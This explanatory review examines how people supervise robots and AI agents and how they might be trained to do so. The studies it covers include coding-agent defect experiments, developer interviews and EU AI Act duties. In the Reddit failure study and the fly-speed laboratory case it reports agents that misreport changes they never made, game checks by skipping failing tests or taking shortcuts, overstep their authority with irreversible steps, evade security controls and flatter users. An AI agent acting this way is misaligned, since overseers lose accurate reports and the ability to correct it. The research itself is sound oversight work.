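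Much of the work was checking the robots' reports of objects they had detected. The CERBERUS supervisor spent most of the final doing this. MARBLE's supervisor reviewed 21 automatic reports of visible objects, of which ten were false and five repeated earlier finds. The supervisor also spotted five objects on video that the software had missed, but was too busy to notice three others despite having received information about them. Three more points would have raised MARBLE's score to 21, still behind the two leaders.

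The CSIRO team studied these delays after the competition in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022). Its two supervisors ran twelve half-hour searches on an outdoor course, mostly with three robots. They could intervene freely in half the runs, but could only check and submit the robots' reports in the rest.

When the supervisors could intervene, they took an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to open a report and another 1 minute 41 seconds to submit it, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds and 31 seconds when they couldn't. In one run, a robot detected the mannequin survivor after 43 seconds, but the supervisor didn't look at the report until more than ten minutes later. The team had not made speed a goal, but a rescue service would have to. The comparison exaggerates how much time intervening added, because each supervisor did the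 hands-off run second, on a course where they had already found most of the objects.

Better software can relieve some of this pressure. CoSTAR's supervisor used to need about 90 seconds to review a report, so 40 reports would have filled the hour. A new screen cut this to about 15 seconds. The team also replaced a paper checklist with a planning assistant that tracked each robot's preparation. Before these changes, launching one robot took more than five and a half minutes on average. In a practice run at the final, the team launched six robots in that time. CoSTAR still finished fifth, with 13 points.

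### Learning when to leave the robots alone

The CSIRO supervisors and their robots found 90 of 96 objects when the supervisors intervened, compared with 81 when the robots chose their own routes. Most of the difference came from one pair of runs in which a narrow gap delayed the robots, where they found 14 objects with intervention and 7 without. In several of the other pairs, the supervisor added little or nothing.

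After watching this, both supervisors, who were experts, said they had underestimated the robots and would step in less often. One recalled a cave run in which they took over because they didn't trust the software, then rolled the robots over and damaged them. The other admitted to intervening more on a day when they were in a bad mood.

One of them suggested that new supervisors should start by watching the robots complete a mission without help. This is easy to arrange and makes sense, given that the novices in the 2026 tunnel experiment intervened too early. But a trainee who sees only successful missions may come to trust the robots too much. The run with the narrow gap would be just as useful to watch, because it shows a situation the robots can't get out of by themselves.

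### Scoring the person as well as the robot

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has developed standard test methods for response robots, which help services that buy a robot tell whether a poor result comes from the robot or its operator. The operator uses the robot to perform a reproducible task, such as crossing rough ground or reading small targets through its camera, usually without being able to see the robot directly. Repeating the task shows how reliably the robot and operator perform together.

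An instructor can measure a trainee's proficiency by dividing the trainee's result by an expert's on the same robot and course, since the expert's result shows roughly what the robot can do. If an expert completes 20 laps in ten minutes and a trainee completes 12, the trainee is at 60%. The instructor can repeat the test months later to see whether the skill has faded. NIST has similar tests for small drones, in which the pilot has to hold the drone in the right position to see targets at the bottom of buckets.

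These tests mainly involve one person and one machine, so they don't show how someone divides attention among several. The CSIRO experiment suggests a way to extend them. An instructor could run the same search with the robots alone, with an expert and with the trainee. If the robots find 10 objects alone, 15 with the expert and 12 with the trainee, the expert adds five objects and the trainee adds two. If they find only nine with the trainee, the trainee is making the team worse, which the instructor couldn't tell by comparing the trainee only with the expert. The robots' results vary between runs, so each score would have to be an average of several.

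### What reaches ordinary fire and rescue services

Very little of this seems to have reached ordinary rescue services. The Swedish firefighters flew one drone at a time, and the pilots among them had about a year of professional flying experience. None of the three simulator projects reports regular use by a rescue service. The Swedish helicopter coordinators practise large emergencies on a table or whiteboard while an exercise leader announces each new event.

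The Challenge teams had engineers on hand, custom robots and years to prepare for a known date. A fire service has none of these, and its supervisor may spend months away from the role doing other work. It also can't copy the competition's rules, which limited the supervisor to one hour and left out the incident commander. In a real search, the commander could relieve the worst bottleneck by assigning a second person to read the robots' reports.

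A fire service could adopt some of the teams' methods at little cost. It could train two supervisors instead of one, change the site for each exercise, and let newcomers watch the robots work before they take charge. The tabletop exercises could also include robots. The leader could announce that a drone has found a possible casualty, that another has lost its link and that the commander wants an update, then ask the supervisor what to do first.

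## How well do people supervise AI agents without special training?

Most people who supervise AI agents start without the rehearsals that the robot teams had. They give a coding agent a task and learn what it gets wrong as they go. Anthropic reports that people who use its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. At that rate, they would take five weeks to match the 100 hours that CSIRO's supervisors had spent with their robots.

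It's less clear whether this use makes people better at catching an agent's mistakes. Most of the evidence comes from programmers, who were the first to use agents heavily. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls agents make through Anthropic's public interface, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Programming also suits experiments because researchers can plant a defect and see whether anyone finds it.

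### An experiment with hidden defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people write short Python programs with a coding agent. The agent put its code straight into the file. Participants could read and edit the code, try it on their own examples, question the agent and run a set of automatic checks. The program had to pass the checks before they could hand it in, but the researchers warned them in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee a correct program.

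Each participant did six tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, had a blatant defect that made the checks fail in another, and had a silent defect that the checks missed in the third. After the first round, participants saw how well their three programs had performed.

One task was to add up what each club member owed. The silent defect made the program ignore refunds, so a member who had paid a $50 charge and received a $50 refund still had a total of $50. Anyone who tried that case would see the mistake, but rerunning the supplied example might not show it.

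People fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. That average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since success ranged from one person in 12 on the hardest task to nine in 12 on the refunds task. Dissanayake and colleagues write that people readily identified the blatant defects, but don't report how many they fixed. That figure would mean little, because nobody could hand in a program until it passed the checks.

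The researchers also traced how far people got in each task with a silent defect.

| Step reached | Tasks (out of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(People fixed two more defects without going through all these steps.)

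Almost everyone did some extra checking, so laziness doesn't explain the failures. People most often went wrong in choosing what to check. Many reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own code, without working out where the code was likely to be wrong. In five tasks, people had output in front of them that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant. Similarly, some participants in the life-support experiment called up the right readings but didn't take them in.

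People who missed a defect rarely suspected it. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix it, they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5. Like the novices in the tunnel experiment, they didn't know they needed help, so they couldn't have asked an instructor for it.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have been spent on the repair. They also spent a larger share of that time not typing (62% versus 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An employer who judged supervisors by how busy they looked could therefore pick the wrong ones. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably indicate whether participants had dealt with the defect either.

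### Does experience with agents help?

Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These figures are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no detectable link with success. People who often handed agents long tasks were no more thorough than people who seldom did.

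A study of 36 people could easily miss a modest benefit from experience, and these participants rated their own experience. Still, there is good reason to expect little benefit, because a programmer who accepts faulty code that passes its tests usually gets no sign of the problem. The fault may surface weeks later, in someone else's work. Daily use of agents therefore gives people plenty of practice at delegating but little feedback on what they missed.

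The second round of the experiment fits this explanation. After seeing their results, participants fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28% in the first round. They were better at recognising a defect and their checks seemed better aimed, though they didn't check more often. One participant had been sure of all three programs, but learning that one had failed led them to suspect a trap and test more thoroughly.

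No group did both rounds without seeing results, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the feedback and how much from practice with the tasks. People who are careful in a laboratory because they suspect a trap may also become less careful at work. Participants' average confidence on these tasks barely changed after the feedback, falling from 4.17 to 4.09.

A blatant defect may make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after a blatant one, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive.

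In the life-support experiment, the effect of an early failure lasted much longer, even through 20 correct diagnoses. This may be because its participants saw the same kind of failure twice. A blatant defect sets off the checks, so people may learn from it only to fix what the checks catch.

### How developers supervise agents at work

The experiment involved low stakes and short programs. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on real jobs, using interviews with 17 software developers in July and August 2025. Most had at least seven years' programming experience and used agents every day. Twelve worked for the same large technology company as the researchers.

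The developers did much of their supervising before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed actions the agent must never take, and agreed on a plan with it. They also split large jobs into small pieces that they could test separately. This early work corresponds to planning and teaching in Sheridan's cycle. The developers did it partly to reduce the amount of reviewing they would have to do.

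The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. If they noticed trouble during a run, it was often from an indirect sign, such as a task taking unusually long. Intervening partway through also worked badly. One developer found that an agent didn't get back on track after a correction, and had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. A rescue supervisor can steer a stuck robot through a gap and then let it carry on, but these developers often couldn't correct an agent and let it continue.

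Developers spent most of their remaining effort reviewing the finished code, which they found hard because they hadn't written it. One spent a long time working out how to change a font size. They also had to review the code again after every correction, since the agent might have changed something else at the same time.

To cope, they used four shortcuts:

- They judged the work by the agent's plan, assuming that the agent had followed it.
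- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's explanations or its summary of changes.
- They trusted the agent in areas they didn't know. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these as necessary adaptations, because nobody can read everything an agent produces. That is reasonable for a prototype, and some developers did supervise more closely when the stakes were higher. One let agents "run wild" on demonstrations, while another read and approved every line of serious software.

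However, the experiment suggests that two of the shortcuts are risky. Tests could not catch the silent defects, which were designed to pass them, and participants still missed most of these defects after an explicit warning about the tests' limits. Trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas is riskiest for the weakest programmers, who are the most likely to do it and who found the fewest defects.

The interviews show what developers say they do, but not how many mistakes they missed. These developers also gave agents fairly small tasks, which made it easier to skip live monitoring. Someone whose agent works unattended all day can lose far more by checking only at the end.

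### What goes wrong, and what people notice

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) draws a much larger collection of failures from users' complaints on Reddit. The researchers searched 163,487 posts from eight communities, dated January 2025 to June 2026, for cases where an agent had carried out a task in a way the user didn't expect or want. They excluded cases where the agent simply couldn't solve the problem. They found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts and sorted them into 23 types in seven groups.

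| Group | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | The agent keeps running long after it has stopped making progress |
| Following instructions and plans | 26.8% | It departs from a plan that the user approved |
| Misreporting | 17.3% | It reports a change that it never made |
| Limits of authority | 15.7% | It takes a step that is hard to undo without asking |
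| Manner towards the user | 6.8% | It sounds more certain than the evidence allows |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | It reveals customers' names |
| Gaming the measure of success | 1.9% | It skips the failing tests instead of fixing the code |

These percentages don't show how often each failure happens, because people post about what annoys or alarms them. A language model also did the sorting, and it missed about a third of the cases in a test against human judgement. The collection is more useful as a list of what can go wrong. For instance, 11.5% of the failures were departures from the expected course, such as an agreed plan, so it is unsafe to judge an agent's work by its plan.

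The kinds of failure reported also changed over the 18 months. Failures to follow instructions and plans fell from 31% of reports to 21%, while the share about stopping and resources rose. A supervisor who learned a year ago what to watch for may now be watching for the wrong things, which is another possible reason experience with agents didn't predict success.

Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 experienced users. They first asked for an example of a task that an agent had handled badly. Only 36 described a specific failure of the kind the researchers meant, and together they covered 14 of the 23 types. Each participant then read short scenarios for five types, and every type was familiar to at least one of them. For example, 13 of the 16 people who read about excessive flattery or apology had experienced it, though nobody had mentioned it unprompted. An instructor who planned a course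 by asking users what goes wrong would therefore miss many types of failure.

Participants also rated how serious each type of failure was and how easy it would be to notice. They tended to think the most serious types, such as an agent getting round a security control or taking a major step without permission, would be the hardest to notice. The correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was fairly strong, at −0.61.

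These are opinions about written scenarios, so they don't measure which failures people would catch. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who hadn't, and they were more willing to delegate again. But people could report only the failures they noticed. Only one person in 14 reported an agent exposing information, which could mean that it is rare or that people seldom find out.

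People do seem to learn from the failures they notice, though not from silent ones. One participant whose agent had changed more than they asked for began stating the limits of each task and reading the actual changes instead of the agent's summary. In the survey, the most common long-term response was to change the instructions, followed by measures such as restricting permissions and checking more by hand.

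### Checking an AI's work day after day

Two studies from German universities looked at teaching, where people review many AI answers. This is similar to reviewing an agent's work, although neither study involved an agent that carries out long tasks by itself.

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked 12 people with grading experience to supervise an AI that had graded student tests. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. All four workshop groups concluded that this was inefficient, because it meant repeating all the grading and then comparing marks as well. One participant blamed the layout of the answers, which looked just like the exams they used to mark by hand.

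The participants later came up with better plans. They could look first at answers with full marks or none, where they expected more mistakes, or at students who had narrowly failed. They also designed screens that would make regrading less tempting, for example by leaving out an "accept" button for each answer.

The workshops didn't measure how many of the AI's errors each approach caught. Regrading gives the supervisor an independent opinion, but regrading every answer takes a lot of time. Suppose eight of the 82 grades are wrong. Someone who spends a minute regrading each of 20 randomly chosen answers has about a 90% chance of finding at least one error. They would find only about two of the eight on average, but they would learn that the AI needs a closer look.

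In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, some of the same researchers (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) then followed eight tutors in their real jobs for three months. The tutors worked on a university statistics course where 159 students used an AI learning assistant. Besides teaching, they had to read at least five of the assistant's conversations a week and comment on anything it did badly.

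The tutors had only five conversations a week to read, but they found the work repetitive, and one called it "like a chore". They discussed the work less and less in their weekly meetings. The drone supervisors in the MIT experiments had trouble paying attention because almost nothing happened. The tutors always had something to read, but it was much the same each time.

The tutors also doubted, with good reason, that their comments made any difference. The lecturer first wanted to see how good the comments were, and the researchers used them to change the assistant only once, in week nine. The tutors were also unsure what they were aiming for. One tutor noticed having objected to something in one conversation and to its opposite in another.

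In week nine the researchers also gave the tutors a new screen that let them choose which conversations to review, share interesting ones with each other, message students and read feedback on their own comments. Tutors liked choosing conversations, which made the work less monotonous, and sharing them created some sense of community. But they still didn't know whether their reviews mattered. The study didn't test whether the new screen helped them spot more mistakes. With only eight tutors on one course, it also can't show how common these problems are.

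A better screen probably can't fix the tutors' main complaint. If nobody acts on a supervisor's corrections or reports back, the supervisor has little reason to keep checking carefully and no way to learn which corrections were right.

### Does using agents wear down a supervisor's skills?

The evidence so far suggests that people supervise agents rather badly and may not improve much just by using them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that using agents makes people worse at supervising them. They apply Bainbridge's argument about fading skills to AI agents but report no experiment of their own.

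People who delegate to agents are expected to lose critical judgement as well as skill in the work itself. Agents also produce more steps and text than anyone can follow, so supervisors lose track of the task.

Part of the problem is approval fatigue. Many agents ask for permission before certain steps, and a person who gets these requests all day stops reading them carefully. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a week, one of them harmful, and each takes 15 seconds to read properly. The supervisor spends 50 minutes reading to catch the harmful one, and could have safely approved the other 199 unread. Mitchell and colleagues describe approval fatigue but don't measure how quickly it sets in or how many harmful requests get through because of it.

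They also suggest that the problem could make itself worse. If developers train agents to produce work that people approve, and tired people approve whatever sounds confident, training will favour confident summaries over careful ones. They do not show that this has happened.

Some of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from measurements. An observational study at several medical centres reported a risk of skill loss among doctors who perform colonoscopies after they worked with AI. In another study, people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker connections between brain regions on EEG recordings. Other research has found that people take fluent writing or citations as a sign that an answer is accurate. Mitchell and colleagues also rely on personal accounts from people who find it hard to stay engaged, and on interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues.

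They infer from this that months of supervising agents will make people worse at catching agents' mistakes. The colonoscopy study is the closest parallel because it concerns skilled people at work, but those doctors weren't supervising agents. The EEG study is much weaker support, since a difference in brain activity during essay writing doesn't show that anyone has become a worse judge of essays. A direct test would measure how many planted errors the same supervisors caught at the beginning and end of a year of supervising agents.

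In the coding experiment, heavy users of agents did not find fewer defects than light users, which is a little evidence that using agents doesn't quickly ruin people's judgement. But the people who knew Python best found the most defects, so if agents cause programming skill to fade, supervision should suffer too. One of the 12 people interviewed before the experiment felt that their coding was "getting rusty" because AI now generated everything.

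Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. The first reply is convincing for actions that nobody can undo. For other actions, its strength depends on whether people find out about their mistakes, as they usually do after following a bad search result.

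The paper proposes six kinds of remedy.

| Remedy | Examples |
|---|---|
| Make people think first | The supervisor writes down a judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation |
| Ask for fewer, better decisions | The agent shows a finished batch of changes together, and software checks whatever needs no judgement |
| Monitor the quality of supervision | The organisation plants known errors, or tracks whether reviews get shorter while approvals stay the same |
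| Train people | They regularly do the work without AI, and practise judging its output and noticing when their own attention slips |
| Limit the workload | They take breaks, rotate between tasks and share long shifts |
| Design the role | The supervisor knows the subject and gains nothing from approving the work |

Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to combine these measures, but they haven't tested the combination, and some of the measures could work against each other. For example, making people stop and think before every approval would add to their fatigue, so an organisation would have to require this only for steps with serious consequences.

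Planted errors seem especially promising because they could supply the feedback that ordinary use lacks. They are the office equivalent of fault injection, and a missed one could show that a supervisor needs a break or more training. The paper warns that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which managers could use to rank staff. Supervisors might then concentrate on finding the planted errors and neglect the real ones. Somebody would also have to remove any planted errors the supervisor missed before the work reached a customer.

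## What training exists for people who oversee AI agents?

The European Union's AI Act will soon require that trained people supervise some AI systems, but it doesn't specify what the training should contain. The Act puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses whether someone can repay a loan. Whether a system is high-risk depends more on its purpose than its technology, so an agent that screens job applicants would be high-risk, while the same agent writing code for a website usually wouldn't be.

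### What the AI Act requires

Under the Act, a provider is a company that supplies an AI system, and a deployer is an organisation that uses one at work. Three articles deal with the people who use or supervise these systems.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Measures to support their staff's "AI literacy" | Now |
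| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | A design that lets people understand, override and stop the system | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products |
| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Competent, trained people to supervise the system | Same dates as Article 14 |

FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that the EU postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months from 2 August 2026. The duties for AI built into products start later, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

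Article 14 is mostly about design. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must enable supervisors to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret the output, override it and stop the system safely. Supervisors must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is a weak requirement, because a warning alone didn't protect most people in the life-support experiment.

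The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for police and border control.

Article 26 requires deployers to choose supervisors with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The European Commission's *Article 26* page leaves deployers free to organise this themselves. Neither article sets a syllabus, a test or a minimum number of practice hours. The proposed US drone rules are more specific, though they require only five hours' experience.

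The text of the Act therefore doesn't settle whether a company can call new supervisors trained after showing them a one-hour video. An organisational chart doesn't show whether the people assigned to supervise can do the job, but IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that teams often point to one and assume it is enough.

Article 4 covers many more people, but it became weaker in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) compares the old and new wording. Companies previously had to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. They now have to take measures to support its development, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

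In November 2025, the European Commission had proposed going further by making itself and the member states responsible for promoting AI literacy, instead of enforcing what it called "unspecified obligations" on companies. The proposal would have kept the training duties for deployers of high-risk systems. Under the final law, companies still have a duty under Article 4, but that duty is easy to meet.

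A European standard may eventually fill in some of the detail. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the German standards body's edition of a draft on human oversight, which was open for public comment until 7 October. Its contents list includes clauses on training material for supervisors, testing for automation bias, and the competence of people who review biometric matches. The clauses on training material and testing are each less than a page long, too short to contain much of a syllabus. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* adds that the standard is mainly for organisations that supply AI systems, so it may lead to better manuals without giving supervisors any more practice.

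### What a supervisor needs, and what training can provide

In the summer of 2025, researchers in computing, psychology, philosophy and law spent a week at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, working out what effective human oversight involves. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, summarise the result as four conditions. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, explain what each one means. How far training can help with each is a matter of judgement, but the division is roughly this:

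| Condition | Meaning | What training can do | What the employer or provider has to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic access | Knowing enough about the system and what an intervention will do | Teach common failures and how to investigate them | Usable records of what the agent did |
| Causal power | Being able to change what the system does | Give practice at stopping the agent and undoing its work | Working controls and permission to use them |
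| Self-control | Being in charge of one's own actions, without exhaustion or threats | Help people notice when they are too tired to check properly | Reasonable hours and protection from pressure |
| Fitting intentions | Wanting to do the job properly | Show why the checks matter | Decent working conditions and no reward for approving everything |

Training helps most with the first condition. It also helps with the second, because stopping an agent mid-task can cause problems. Suppose an agent is moving 3,000 customer records from one database to another, deleting each original as it goes. If the supervisor stops it after 1,200, neither database is complete. A supervisor who has practised this will know whether to let the agent finish, restore the old database or call someone first. Without practice, a supervisor might hesitate or make things worse.

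The other two conditions depend mainly on the job. The university tutors who felt that reviewing an AI assistant was "like a chore" doubted that anyone used their comments. A course on why reviewing matters probably wouldn't have changed that for long.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, developed the seminar's ideas into a framework. They write that oversight doesn't happen by accident, and that organisations have to choose people for the role and train them. They also distinguish three increasingly demanding goals, which would call for different exercises:

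- In a handover, the person takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits, so they have to practise doing the work themselves.
- Error detection means finding bad output and deciding whether to override it. An instructor can teach this with planted errors.
- For synergy, the person has to correct the AI when it is wrong and leave it alone when it is right, so that the two together do better than either alone. An exercise for this must also count needless corrections.

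The framework also distinguishes between people who correct individual outputs as they appear, people who look for patterns over weeks, and people who enforce regulations. In a hospital that uses AI to read brain scans, a senior radiologist might audit diagnoses while a safety officer watches for a gradual decline in the system's accuracy. The radiologist needs practice with difficult scans and the safety officer needs to understand statistics, so a single course on "human oversight" would not suit either of them very well.

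Who is qualified to do this work is still an open question, according to Gaube and colleagues. Their framework came from discussion between experts, so it is a sensible checklist for designing a course but not evidence that the course would work.

### What employers owe their supervisors

Much of the Dagstuhl list is outside a supervisor's control. Passi and Singh (2026) make this their main point in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer for the research institute Data & Society. It draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where scientists were testing how well coding agents did ordinary research tasks. Passi also co-wrote the interviews with developers and the paper on agents pushing people out of the loop, so the primer isn't entirely independent of those sources. But the fieldwork is new, and it shows why general AI training has limits.

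In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The laboratory averages each fly's speed and then averages across the flies, but the agent used a single fly to represent the group. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group's average, so the result fell within the permitted error and the agent passed. The scientists found the shortcut only when they checked how the agent had reached its answer.

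Suppose an agent has to find the mean speed of a group of four flies but looks only at the third fly. If the flies' average speeds are 8, 12, 13 and 19 millimetres per second, the agent gets 13, which is correct. If the next four average 9, 13, 20 and 22, it gets 20, but the right answer is 16. Someone who checked only the first result would have no reason to expect the second to be wrong.

A general course on AI could warn people that agents take shortcuts, but a supervisor would have to know how the laboratory analyses flies to recognise this one. The case would make a good exercise for new laboratory members, who could review the finished result and the agent's code and decide whether to accept the work.

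In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher first looked at a plot of the left and right legs, which should alternate as the fly walks. If they don't, something has gone wrong. This check is quick and easy to teach, but it can miss errors. If the agent mixes up a programming language that counts from zero with one that counts from one, every label can shift by one video frame while the plot still looks fine. Trainees therefore need to learn what a check can miss as well as how to do it.

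These scientists were testing agents, so it was their job to examine the results closely. Most people who use agents have other work to do. Passi and Singh cite a run in which five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log was 7,230 words long, which takes about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. Better training might help someone find the important lines sooner, but nobody could read every such log in full and still save time by using the agents.

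Passi and Singh want deployers to give supervisors time, training, authority and enough knowledge of the subject. Deployers should decide in advance who may halt an agent, revoke its passwords, order a rerun or challenge a result before anyone relies on it. They should also secure access to the records they would need after a failure. Otherwise the supervisor becomes what the primer calls a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for a failure they had no real chance of preventing.

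This seems right, and it means an employer can't meet its responsibilities just by sending people on a course. But the primer doesn't measure the effect of training or say how much is enough.

### Experiments on preparing people

*Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming* (Lange, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of learning to work with an AI partner on an unfamiliar logistics task. One group received early guidance on how to use the AI's help, while the other learned at its own pace. The guided group worked with the AI much more robustly and tended to score higher. Using the agent made the most difference when the stakes were highest.

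That supports starting beginners with guidance instead of letting them experiment with an agent, which is how most people learn today. The finding about timing came from an analysis after the fact, so it needs a new test. The guidance covered how to make good use of the AI's help, but a supervisor also has to notice when that help is wrong. Someone could become very good at using the help without getting better at noticing its errors.

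*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) examined whether people can judge an AI they know is usually right. In the first of two studies, 192 people recruited online answered difficult two-choice questions. They could discuss each question with a version of GPT-4 that answered 75% of the questions correctly. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, because considering the opposite view is a known way to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

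Reading both arguments helped people when the model was wrong, but it gave no overall advantage. For example, suppose the model answers 75 of 100 questions correctly. If reading both arguments helps someone catch five more of the 25 wrong answers but also leads them to reject five more of the right ones, their score stays the same.

Accepting five needless delays to catch five errors could still be worthwhile when an agent is about to delete a company's files.

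In the second study, participants read long answers from the model and researched them online. One group also got structured guidance from the model on how to check its claims, but this gave no overall advantage. After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Telling supervisors to do their own research may therefore make them more confident without making them more accurate.

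Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people talking to a language model had done better than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. They may have asked more about the harder questions, so this doesn't prove that the conversation misled them. Much of the earlier success could have come from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. That strategy works less well as models come to know nearly everything their supervisors know.

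These studies tested procedures rather than courses, and participants practised only briefly. They also used a 2023 model that today's models easily surpass. However, the difficulty of judging a system that is usually right remains, since better models are right more often.

More detailed displays don't seem to help people judge an AI's advice either. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. The plainest version showed only the overall advice, and the others added explanations, separate advice for each type of data the AI had used, or both. People relied on the AI appropriately in 66.9% of cases with the richest version and 61.8% with the plainest, but they would have scored 75% by accepting all of its advice. The richest version raised the score because people accepted more of the advice, and they were no better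 at telling good advice from bad.

Across all four versions, people rejected about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice. Counting the first as hits and the second as false alarms gives a d′ of about 0.3, compared with 2.1 for the trainee in the search example who had to tell people from warm rocks. An instructor who looked only at the overall score could easily mistake greater trust for better judgement.

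### Teaching people where a model fails

If people can't easily tell good advice from bad, perhaps they can learn which kinds of task an AI gets wrong. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, tried this with crowd workers, who answered questions about short texts with an AI's help. The lesson repeated four steps:

1. The person answered a question chosen for the lesson.
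2. They found out whether they and the AI had been right.
3. They saw what that question had in common with similar ones.
4. They wrote down when they should trust the AI on questions like these.

Software chose the examples, based on the assumption that people facing a new question remember similar ones from the lesson and do what worked there, or fall back on habit if none come to mind. It added examples one at a time, each time picking the one expected to prevent the most mistakes. The right lesson depended on the person as well as the AI, because it makes sense to accept a mediocre AI's advice on subjects where one's own answers would be even worse.

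About half the people who took the lesson worked out where the AI tended to fail, and their performance improved. This is encouraging, but they may also have been the more attentive people, who would have done better anyway. The other half didn't learn the lesson's main point, so a record of attendance would be weak evidence that someone had learned it.

Mozannar's later work gave people written rules instead of leaving them to find the pattern themselves. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) reports that these lessons improved accuracy when people looked for traffic lights in blurry road pictures with an AI's help. The lessons made no difference when people answered exam questions with a language model. They got about 75% right either way, slightly more than the model alone.

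Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the lesson had failed with the language model. They first asked whether the model's mistakes formed any patterns worth teaching, using two measures:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{errors that fit the pattern}}{\text{all errors}}$$

$$\text{error ratio} = \frac{\text{errors that fit the pattern}}{\text{correct answers that fit the pattern}}$$

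Suppose an office agent has made 50 mistakes, including 12 in appointments across time zones. It got 18 other such appointments right. The coverage is 12/50, or 24%, so a supervisor who learned to check these appointments would be checking the work that contains about a quarter of the mistakes. The error ratio is 12/18, or 0.67, so the agent gets two in five of these appointments wrong. Stringham and colleagues counted a pattern as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, or at least one mistake in every three attempts.

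The models' errors on school mathematics problems did show such patterns. Five skills passed the threshold for GPT-3.5 and together accounted for 37.6% of its errors. For the more capable GPT-4o, only one skill did, and it accounted for 11.2%. The researchers sorted the problems by existing school standards, so they may have missed patterns that cut across those categories. Still, the comparison suggests that there may be less to teach as models improve. Someone who had learned GPT-4o's one weak skill would have had no warning about nearly nine-tenths of its mistakes, and the lesson might not apply to the next version of the model.

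The second problem was finding the patterns automatically. One method came close to finding the known patterns by having a language model read the mistakes and describe what they had in common. The method from the 2023 study did not come close, so that study's participants may have received poor lessons.

The third problem was that people got no credit on the test for knowing that a model was likely to get a question wrong if they couldn't answer it themselves. Stringham and colleagues therefore asked people to predict whether the model would succeed or fail. Teaching improved these predictions but not the joint accuracy of people and the model.

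The new measure suits many supervisors of agents. A manager who expects an agent to get a tax calculation wrong can send it to an accountant instead of doing it themselves. In a small firm with no accountant, the same knowledge would be less useful. A course should probably measure both whether supervisors can spot trouble and whether anything gets fixed as a result, since an employer needs to know both.

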